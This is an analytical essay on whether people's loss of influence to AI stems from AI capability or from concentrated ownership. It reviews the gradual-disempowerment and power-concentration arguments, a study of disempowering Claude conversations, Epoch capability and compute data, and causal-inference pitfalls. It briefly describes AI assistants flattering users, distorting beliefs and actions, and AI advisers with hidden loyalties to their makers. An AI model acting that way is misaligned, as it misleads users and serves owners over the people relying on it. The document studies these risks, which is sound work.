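# Separating the effects of AI capability from the effects of concentrated AI ownership

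## Two explanations for people losing influence to AI

A few very well-funded organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide who may use them and on what terms. Many researchers worry that ordinary people will lose influence over economic, political and cultural outcomes as these systems take over more of the work that people do now.

Researchers disagree about why people lose influence to AI. On the design-driven account, the cause is what AI systems are and do, whoever owns them. Once machines can do most jobs, companies and governments need people less. On the ownership-driven account, people lose influence because a few owners control AI and use it for their own ends. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice because the most capable AI systems also have the fewest owners.

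### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the design-driven account. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but mainly because institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn money because firms need their work, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend.

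States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.

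The next step is that AI replaces people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work at once, which would leave displaced workers with far fewer alternatives. Firms that let faster AI systems make decisions would outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. The process can also advance faster than the technology, because people stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire.

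As AI replaces people, institutions face less pressure to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. The governments of these states live largely on income such as oil revenue. They tax their citizens little, citizens take less part in politics, and the governments use the oil money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position. If it had also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse to act against a crowd.

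Oil states are good evidence that dependence on citizens matters, but they don't help much in separating the two accounts. A government funded by oil does not need its taxpayers, and it usually controls the oil too. Either fact could explain why it neglects its citizens.

Losses in one domain can then spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Fixing a loss of influence in one domain can also cause a loss in another. If AI eliminated most wages and the state paid everyone an income instead, people would rely on a state that no longer needed them, which would weaken their political influence.

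The most distinctive feature of this argument is that people can lose influence without anyone seeking power. Managers, ministers and consumers each follow local incentives, and every AI system may do exactly what its operator asked. People can also lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while they direct a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Because general prosperity could hide the relative kind, they propose separate indicators of human influence, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI.

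The argument is a chain of reasoning about incentives, supported by historical comparison. It does not estimate how much influence people have lost to AI so far, or how much they would lose if AI ownership were distributed differently.

### The power-concentration argument

The ownership-driven account assumes that AI systems are *aligned*, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their makers or users intended. Because these systems do what their controllers want, a group that controls a great many of them gains a great deal of power, and everyone else loses power by comparison.

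*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. Automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital. It would also let small groups carry out projects that used to need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with a workforce of AI systems. The gain would go mainly to those with access to the best systems, and companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If AI automated AI research, the leading developer might pull further ahead of its rivals.

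Control over AI could lead to political power in several ways. An official might command military systems that developers had trained to obey that official above the law. A company might grow rich enough to bypass governments, or its AI advisers might give millions of people advice that subtly favours the company. 80,000 Hours expects these dynamics to reinforce one another, but reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most.

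Carvalho (2025) makes an economic version of the argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asking "who controls those who control the AI". A firm that has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI cannot easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise prices and take much of the profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppliers acting together could also cut off a firm they disliked, or an entire country, with an effect like a national strike. This power depends on advanced AI being scarce. If it became cheap enough for small organisations to run on their own computers, a threat to withhold it would have little effect. Carvalho thinks cheaper AI would reduce the danger but not eliminate it, because a few companies might still dominate the applications built on the models.

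Concentrated ownership does not automatically lead to a loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone who claims concentrated ownership leads to permanent disempowerment has to explain how the owners' influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. 80,000 Hours itself lists reasons why power might stay distributed: AI may never become powerful enough, those who are behind may catch up, and voters, civil society and the media will fight to keep their power.

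The two accounts also share the claim that governments and elites will have less reason to look after citizens once they no longer need citizens' work. Carvalho and 80,000 Hours both argue this, and it is the central mechanism of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Carvalho adds that this could happen however concentrated the AI industry is. A falling labour share, or a government that grows less responsive as its tax base shifts towards AI companies, is therefore consistent with both accounts.

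### Whether the owners would lose power too

The two explanations differ on who ends up with the power that ordinary people lose. The researcher Tom Davidson discusses this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that human labour may lose its value and that states may then neglect their citizens. But he sees little reason to expect owners and political leaders to lose power too, as long as AI is aligned.

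Davidson's case is partly about money. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers would push their pay down towards the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. People who still had the money would still decide which films, ideas and products succeed.

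The rest of his case is about coordination. He estimates that only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. He doubts that so few people would compete until they had all lost control if truthful AI advisers could warn them where events were heading. He concludes that the process would instead end in extreme concentration of power among humans. He guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

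Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means only that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well, he thinks the argument still holds without relying on either misalignment or concentrated power. In his view, Davidson's objection would succeed only if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

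He also denied that formal power guarantees real power. The British tax authority collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say over that money and now has almost none. The person at the top of a company or a ministry often serves the institution more than they control it, and an AI system that works for the institution may put its interests above that person's. Wealth doesn't protect owners from cultural influence either. Kulveit's example was Elon Musk, whose opinions respond to anonymous social media accounts run by people with a tiny fraction of his money.

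Davidson was not persuaded, and replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture and that officials who saw a government system working against them could change its goals. Another commenter disputed the royal example. Charles I was beheaded after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II was overthrown, so the British crown's decline looks more like a series of forced surrenders than a slow drift. The objection seems right about the history, but it does less to weaken the general point that a person can own something on paper and have little say in what it does.

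A second member of the paper's team described how people could lose influence without any deception. An owner might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

Davidson's attempt to make the best case against his own view is the most useful part of the exchange for telling the accounts apart. He imagines about 20 frontier AI companies (those building the most capable systems), spread across several geopolitical blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for sale. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so firms that sell candid systems lose business. The systems do not seek power, but they do not fully serve human interests either, and people hand more and more decisions to them. There are too many companies and governments to agree on a halt. Davidson calls this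 scenario coherent, although he doubts that culture would change on the scale it requires. He avoided a version that began with a small elite because he found it hard to explain how such an elite would lose control. If that reasoning is sound, wider ownership could make it harder to stop a loss of influence caused by the systems' design.

Neither side has data on what will happen to owners, and that question may go unanswered for a long time. Ordinary people lose influence on either view. Researchers can hope to find out sooner whether ordinary people would lose less if many more organisations controlled equally capable systems.

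### Terms for separating the two causes

A system's *design* is what it can do and what its developers trained it to pursue. *Capability*, one part of design, is how well the system performs across tasks. Researchers usually summarise it with an index of benchmark scores. *Ownership concentration* is how few organisations control what AI depends on: chips, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), distribution channels and votes inside AI companies.

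*Confounding* means mistaking one factor's effect for another's because the two factors occur together. Suppose a study finds that workers have less bargaining power in industries that use the most capable AI. The obvious explanation is that capable AI replaces workers, but concentrated ownership could produce the same pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly in which the computing needs of frontier development have left five companies in control of the leading models. The industries with the most capable AI would then also depend most on a few suppliers, which might be putting pressure on employers, who in turn put pressure on their staff. The study's finding would not show which explanation was right.

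More data of the same kind would not help, because the data lack *overlap*, meaning cases in which one factor is high while the other is low. A researcher would need to observe, for instance, a highly capable model controlled by many independent organisations. Such cases are most likely to come from a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor and leaves the others roughly unchanged. For example, a company's ownership might change while its model stays the same.

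Even with good cases, design is hard to separate fully from ownership, because owners choose what a system is trained to pursue. If an AI adviser favours the company that built it, users experience the bias as a feature of the system, but it may exist because the owner ordered it or never checked whether training had introduced it. A study that compared only systems with identical training goals would exclude one of the main ways owners exert influence, and so make ownership look less important than it is.

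The opposite error is also possible. In Davidson's imagined market, every company sells flattering AI because customers pay for it, so a new owner would probably keep the product unchanged. Only features that would remain under a new owner clearly support the design-driven account.

### What each account predicts

Two hypothetical cases help separate the effects of AI capability from those of concentrated ownership. In the first, AI is as capable as the best current systems, but many independent organisations control it. In the second, a few organisations control AI that is too weak to replace most workers.

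| Case | Design-driven account | Ownership-driven account |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable AI, wide ownership | Influence still falls, because institutions still need people less | Influence largely holds, because no small group can direct AI or withhold it |
| Weak AI, narrow ownership | Influence largely holds, because institutions still need people's work, taxes and consent | Influence falls somewhat, as far as owners can exploit their control of access and information |

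Capable AI under wide ownership is a better test of the two explanations than weak AI under concentrated ownership. Owners of weak AI have less to exploit, and 80,000 Hours lists limited capability among the reasons power might stay distributed, so the ownership explanation predicts only a modest loss of influence when AI is weak. The two causes may also do most of their damage in combination.

If the design-driven account is right, breaking up AI companies would leave most of the problem in place. Governments would need measures like those Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation. If the ownership-driven account is right, two measures that 80,000 Hours suggests, wider access to the best systems and audits for hidden loyalties, could protect much of people's influence even as machines took over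 their work.

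## Measuring influence, capability and ownership separately

Testing these predictions requires separate measures of human influence, AI capability and ownership concentration, and none of them should also be measuring another. Suppose a study measured lost human influence by the share of office work that AI does. More capable AI does more office work, so the study would find that capability reduces influence even if workers had kept all their bargaining power. A study that counted only the makers of top-scoring models as owners would likewise confuse ownership with capability.

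### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people.

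Their cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are. They also want tests of whether frontier systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies, since most existing benchmarks cover quantifiable technical tasks. In politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. They would also measure AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

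These proposals include no numbers, and most would measure how much AI does rather than how much people can still change. A company might let AI place most of its orders within limits that the staff set and revise every month. The fraction of decisions made by AI would jump, but the staff would lose very little influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that researchers still have to work out how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

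Indicators of AI's role are more useful for separating the two accounts when used to measure how heavily an industry or country relies on AI. The outcome should be something people can or cannot do, such as win a pay rise by threatening to strike, or get a policy changed when most voters want it changed. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to this. Legislative complexity is a much weaker choice, because laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

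One advantage of the list is that none of its indicators depends on who owns the AI. AI's share of GDP, for example, would be the same whether the income went to one company or a thousand, so a researcher could compare it with ownership data without circular reasoning.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower kind of influence: how far people keep their own beliefs and make their own choices when they talk to the AI assistant Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

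They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press the person to rank economic needs above nature when they do not hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates the person's position.

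A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. For instance, they rated reality distortion as severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, and action distortion as severe if the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life. They looked separately for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it.

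The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level, which is a fairly loose test on such a short scale. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the reported rates are probably a little low.

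Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and severe potential for distorted actions each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion alone.

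Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and detected no actual value distortion. They regard these figures as likely lower bounds, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so.

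The researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in topics cannot explain the whole increase.

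But the increase built up over several months instead of jumping at the release, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about mistakes, and troubled personal conversations become a larger share of the rated conversations. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. This lends some support to a premise of Davidson's imagined market, that customers prefer AI that flatters them. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

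A further experiment tested whether training would reward disempowering replies. Anthropic's developers steer an assistant during training with a *preference model*, which is trained to predict which answers people favour. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the replies that a standard preference model ranked highest did not make such answers much more or less common. The experiment therefore did not find that the training signal amplified any commercial pressure towards flattery that may exist.

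The study is limited as evidence on the two accounts because all of its conversations took place on one company's product, so ownership does not vary. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between providers because the models behave differently and attract different users. They published their prompts and rating scales so that others could repeat the analysis, but only another provider has comparable conversations to run it on. Outsiders also cannot check the original result against the transcripts, which Anthropic holds and its own models rated.

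The definition is also narrower than human influence as a whole. The researchers deliberately allow that a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation, if the prisoner sees it accurately and acts on their own values. By the same reasoning, a worker who has lost her job to AI and understands exactly why is not situationally disempowered. Both accounts are mainly about people like her, so low rates of situational disempowerment in this study provide little evidence about whether either is right.

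### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Capability is easier to measure than influence, but a single benchmark is not enough, because once new models all score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

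expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as their benchmarks overlap enough. If one model was tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its scores link the two, so models tested on only one of them can also be compared.

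The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by the evaluation organisation METR. Researchers can use ECI scores to compare models, but cannot add them up to calculate a company's share of the world's AI capability.

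The ECI is useful for separating capability from ownership mainly because Epoch AI calculates it only from benchmark results, with no assumptions about a model's developer, release date or computing power. If the index rises with compute or with concentrated ownership, that relationship was not built into the method.

The ECI covers only the capability part of a system's design, so a candid assistant and a flattering one could have the same score. It can give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its own field. It also hides uneven abilities, since a model that scores 155 overall might perform at a level of 160 in mathematics. A model qualifies only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

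Models that companies keep to themselves usually have no ECI score, so the ECI frontier reflects the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, and Epoch AI lists no score for it in data running to August 2026, although the list includes Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5. An unreleased model can still affect people's influence if its owner uses it internally.

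Some errors in the index probably vary with ownership, which is a more serious problem for this purpose. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index overstates the capability of the most widely available models. The index also omits unreleased models, so it understates what the most secretive companies have. Both errors would make the gap between these companies' models and widely available ones look smaller than it is.

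Suppose a researcher compares an open-weight model and a closed one with equal scores, and finds that people keep more influence where the open model is used. This could be because control of the open model is more widely shared, or because the open model is less capable in ways the scores didn't measure.

Developers' own reports can also be selective. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they make the developer look good. Epoch runs the index independently, but it discloses that Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, funded the paper behind the index and that members of DeepMind's safety team helped write it.

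### Four layers of ownership

Ownership is harder to reduce to a number, because different organisations can control the chips, weights, distribution and company votes behind the same AI system. An organisation that owns the chips can refuse to run a model, and one that holds the weights can copy, retrain or publish it. The organisation that controls distribution decides who gets access and at what price, and the one that controls the votes can replace the people who make all these decisions.

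Researchers have the best data on chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are *hyperscalers*, companies with enormous data centres, and together they own most of the world's AI computing capacity, or *compute*. According to Epoch AI, they held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI summary puts their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The two rises are similar, so the upward trend looks more dependable than the exact level.

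Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes roughly a quarter of world compute to Google and just over 5% to all Chinese companies together, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. The figures for individual hyperscalers are less certain than their combined share. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has disclosed that four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them.

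OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in these figures because they rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that provides it. In 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Chip ownership alone therefore greatly understates how much two of the most important AI developers control.

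Both companies develop and control their own models, but they share distribution with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sell access to one or both companies' models through their cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that such sales brought in around 20–25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models in 2025.

The terms can change even if the model and the chips stay the same. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models, but it stopped after the companies renegotiated in April 2026. The developer may also have no say over how a cloud company uses the chips that serve these customers.

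Rivals can depend on one another across layers. Google competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, but also rents chips to Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has rented an entire data centre to Anthropic while developing competing models under the name SpaceXAI. Counting Google and Anthropic as two independent owners makes the market look more open than it would be if Google threatened to withdraw its chips in a dispute.

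Measuring voting control requires documents such as company charters, share registers and shareholder agreements. Chip data cannot replace them, because Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria, and some data centres have several co-owners. Votes can be more concentrated than shares, because some companies issue shares that carry extra votes. A change in who holds the votes might change what a company does with its chips, models and sales channels, even if it keeps all of them.

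### A worked example with compute

The *Herfindahl index* is a common measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each organisation's percentage share of the total. It ranges from close to zero, when many organisations each have a tiny share, to 10,000, when one organisation has everything. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the compute that five developers used in December 2025, whether owned or rented. It measures this compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed as a given mix of chips.

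| Developer | Median estimate, thousand H100-equivalents | 90% range, thousands | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | | 100% | 2,219 |

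The index is about 2,220. Five developers with equal shares would give 2,000, the lowest value possible for a group of five, so most of the result comes from the decision to count five. The calculation also shows that compute is spread fairly evenly among them.

Errors in the estimates change this result only slightly. If Google DeepMind's compute were at the top of its estimated range and the others stayed at their medians, the index would rise to about 2,450. Anthropic's figure is somewhat uncertain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's data-centre power at about three-quarters of its own. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was only about 42% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's compute had also been 42% of OpenAI's, the index would be about 2,320.

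Restricting the index to five developers hides much more than these errors do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other uses such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

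In one of Epoch's scenarios, 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation, and the five would have about 38% of them. Their shares would contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide index. The users of the other 62% would add to that, but Epoch has no full breakdown of them.

The restriction can also hide a trend. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's tripled. If all five developers grew at the same rate, and faster than everyone else, their shares of the five-company total would not change and the index would stay at 2,220. But their share of world compute could double, which would quadruple their contribution to a worldwide index. A study of whether concentration reduces people's influence would then record no change in concentration when it had risen sharply.

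Measured concentration is higher when counting owners of compute instead of users. Google owned about 25% of world compute, Meta roughly 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together about 36%. Even if those last three held equal shares, the five hyperscalers would contribute about 1,150 points to a worldwide index of chip ownership, several times what the five developers contribute to an index of use. The ownership index is the one needed to study who could cut off the supply of compute, and the index of use is the one needed to study who can train the largest models.

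### Comparing compute with capability

Epoch AI's data also allow a rough check on how closely compute and capability go together. The next table shows each developer's highest ECI score, first among models released by the end of 2025 and then among those released by mid-August 2026. It adds three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to the five in the compute estimates.

| Developer | Best score by end of 2025 | Best score by mid-August 2026 |
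|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 146.9 | 156.2 |
| Moonshot | 146.1 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 |
| DeepSeek | 146.5 | 155.2 |

At the end of 2025, the three developers with the most compute also had the three highest scores, in the same order. But Meta's best model scored 14 points lower than SpaceXAI's, even though Meta probably had more compute. Timing may partly explain this, since Meta had made frontier AI a priority only late that year, and compute used in December may not produce a released model until spring.

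By August 2026, the two rankings matched less closely. Anthropic had the highest score, although it had ranked third in compute eight months earlier, and SpaceXAI was still slightly ahead of Meta. Neither ranking is very firm, because the uncertainty ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute overlap widely, as do those for Anthropic's and OpenAI's best scores.

The gap between the five and other developers is clearer in compute than in capability. Epoch AI thinks the five probably have the most compute of any developers in the world. Chinese companies together owned roughly one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as many as Meta's AI lab alone was using. Chips rented abroad or smuggled into China would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

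On capability, by contrast, Moonshot's best model scored slightly above the best from Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. Those four developers, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, were all within about two points of one another, well inside the margin of error. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead, by four to five points. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so that lead amounts to about four months.

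Compute is therefore a poor measure of capability. Ranking companies' capability by their compute would put Moonshot far below Meta, even though their best models perform about equally well. Using capability to judge who controls compute would make a company that may depend on a small supply of chips look as secure as one that owns a tenth of the world's chips.

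## What the frontier data can and cannot identify

If capability and ownership concentration always rise together, researchers cannot separate their effects, even with perfect measures of both. The reason they rise together also matters, because it determines which comparisons are fair.

### How money and capability feed each other

Building a frontier model takes capital, which developers spend on compute and skilled researchers to make their models more capable. More capable models earn revenue, which adds to the developers' capital directly and by attracting investors. Few organisations can afford to enter this loop, so it keeps the number of owners small while it raises capability.

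Researchers often draw such relationships as a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Here the arrows run in a circle, from capital to compute and talent, to capability, to revenue, and back to capital. Two more arrows lead to human influence, one from capability and one from ownership. The design-driven and ownership-driven accounts disagree about how strong these two effects are.

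There is good evidence that more compute leads to greater capability. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model late in the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best early one. The researchers conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

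The main analysis left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. When the ten reasoning models in the data were added, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

Money matters less for building models that only match an older frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell about 50-fold over the period, so an organisation with modest funds can build what only rich ones could build a few years earlier. Widely owned, capable AI is therefore more likely to exist just behind the frontier than at it.

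### Controlling for capability or for ownership

A common way to separate two causes is to *control* for one of them by comparing cases in which it is the same. A study of ownership might compare industries that use equally capable AI but differ in how concentrated their suppliers are. This comparison would leave out any effect that ownership has through capability. Capability is a *mediator*, a factor through which a cause has its effect, as well as a confounder, because owners' money buys the compute that makes AI capable.

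Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of ownership concentration directly reduces people's influence by 2 points. It also pools enough money to raise capability by one unit, which reduces their influence by another 3 points. The full effect of ownership is then 5 points, but a study that compared only cases of equal capability would measure only the direct effect of 2 points.

Controlling for ownership causes the same problem in a study of capability. A more capable model can draw customers from rivals and leave fewer suppliers in the market. Firms that have reorganised their work around it may then face the hold-up problem Carvalho describes. Any influence workers lose as a result is partly an effect of capability, but a study that held ownership constant would omit it.

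*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses 17 small causal diagrams to show when adding a control helps and when it does harm. Controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Controlling for something the mediator causes also blocks some of that effect, though less of it. A study of ownership that did not control for capability, but did control for the number of people using each model, would still remove some of the effect ownership has through capability, because capable models attract users.

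Correlations alone cannot show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, points out that both meet the usual arithmetic conditions for omitted-variable bias. But a researcher who wants the full effect of a cause should control for confounders and not for mediators, and telling them apart requires knowing how the causes work.

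The study by Mertens and colleagues separates the effect of each developer from the effect of compute, and at the frontier the developer effects are modest. These effects measure how efficiently a company uses its compute. They exclude its ability to pay for that compute, which is one of the main advantages a rich owner has. Modest developer effects therefore do not show that it hardly matters who runs an AI company.

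Ownership and capability affect each other, so each mediates the other's effect. Dating the measurements can help show which variables to control for. Ownership in 2024 may affect capability in 2025, which may affect ownership in 2026. A study of the effect of 2025 capability should therefore control for ownership in 2024, which could have affected both capability and people's influence, but not for ownership in 2026, which capability helped to produce. Likewise, a study of the effect of 2024 ownership should not control for capability in 2025. Annual data can't show this order if a company releases a model, uses it to raise money and buys more chips within the same year.

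A researcher may still have good reason to hold capability constant. A government that required an AI company to license its existing model to rivals would change who controls the model without changing what it can do. Evaluating that policy requires the effect of ownership at a fixed level of capability. If the government instead broke up the company, and its successors could not afford to train frontier models, capability would also change, and evaluating the breakup would require the full effect of ownership.

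Even the effect at fixed capability is hard to estimate, because other factors may affect both capability and influence. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of estimating how education affects wages using only people who have jobs. Education helps people get jobs, so workers with little education may have other advantages, such as useful contacts. Comparing them with educated workers could understate education's effect on wages.

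Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose two industries use equally capable systems, but one buys from a single rich supplier and the other from many small ones. The second industry may have got such good systems because its work was already fully digital. Digital work may also be easier to move abroad, which would weaken that industry's workers for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing the two industries would then make concentrated ownership look less harmful than it is, unless the researcher also measured how digital each industry was.

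### A four-cell example

An invented example shows what remains unknown even without such complications. Suppose researchers score the loss of influence in each industry from 0 to 100. The average loss is 10 where capability and ownership concentration are both low, and 50 where both are high. No industry has one high and the other low.

| | Wide ownership | Concentrated ownership |
|---|---|---|
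| **Low capability** | 10 | No cases |
| **High capability** | No cases | 50 |

The researchers can fill the two empty cells in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Low capability, wide ownership | High capability, wide ownership | Low capability, concentrated ownership | High capability, concentrated ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only capability matters | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Only ownership matters | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
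| Both are needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Each explanation reproduces the observed 10 and 50 exactly. So do many others, including one in which capability and ownership each add 20 points, making both empty cells 30. Let *a* be the effect of high capability alone, *b* the effect of concentrated ownership alone, and *c* any extra effect of having both. We can infer only that *a* + *b* + *c* = 40. Observing more frontier industries would make our estimate of this sum more precise, but would not let us estimate *a*, *b* and *c* separately.

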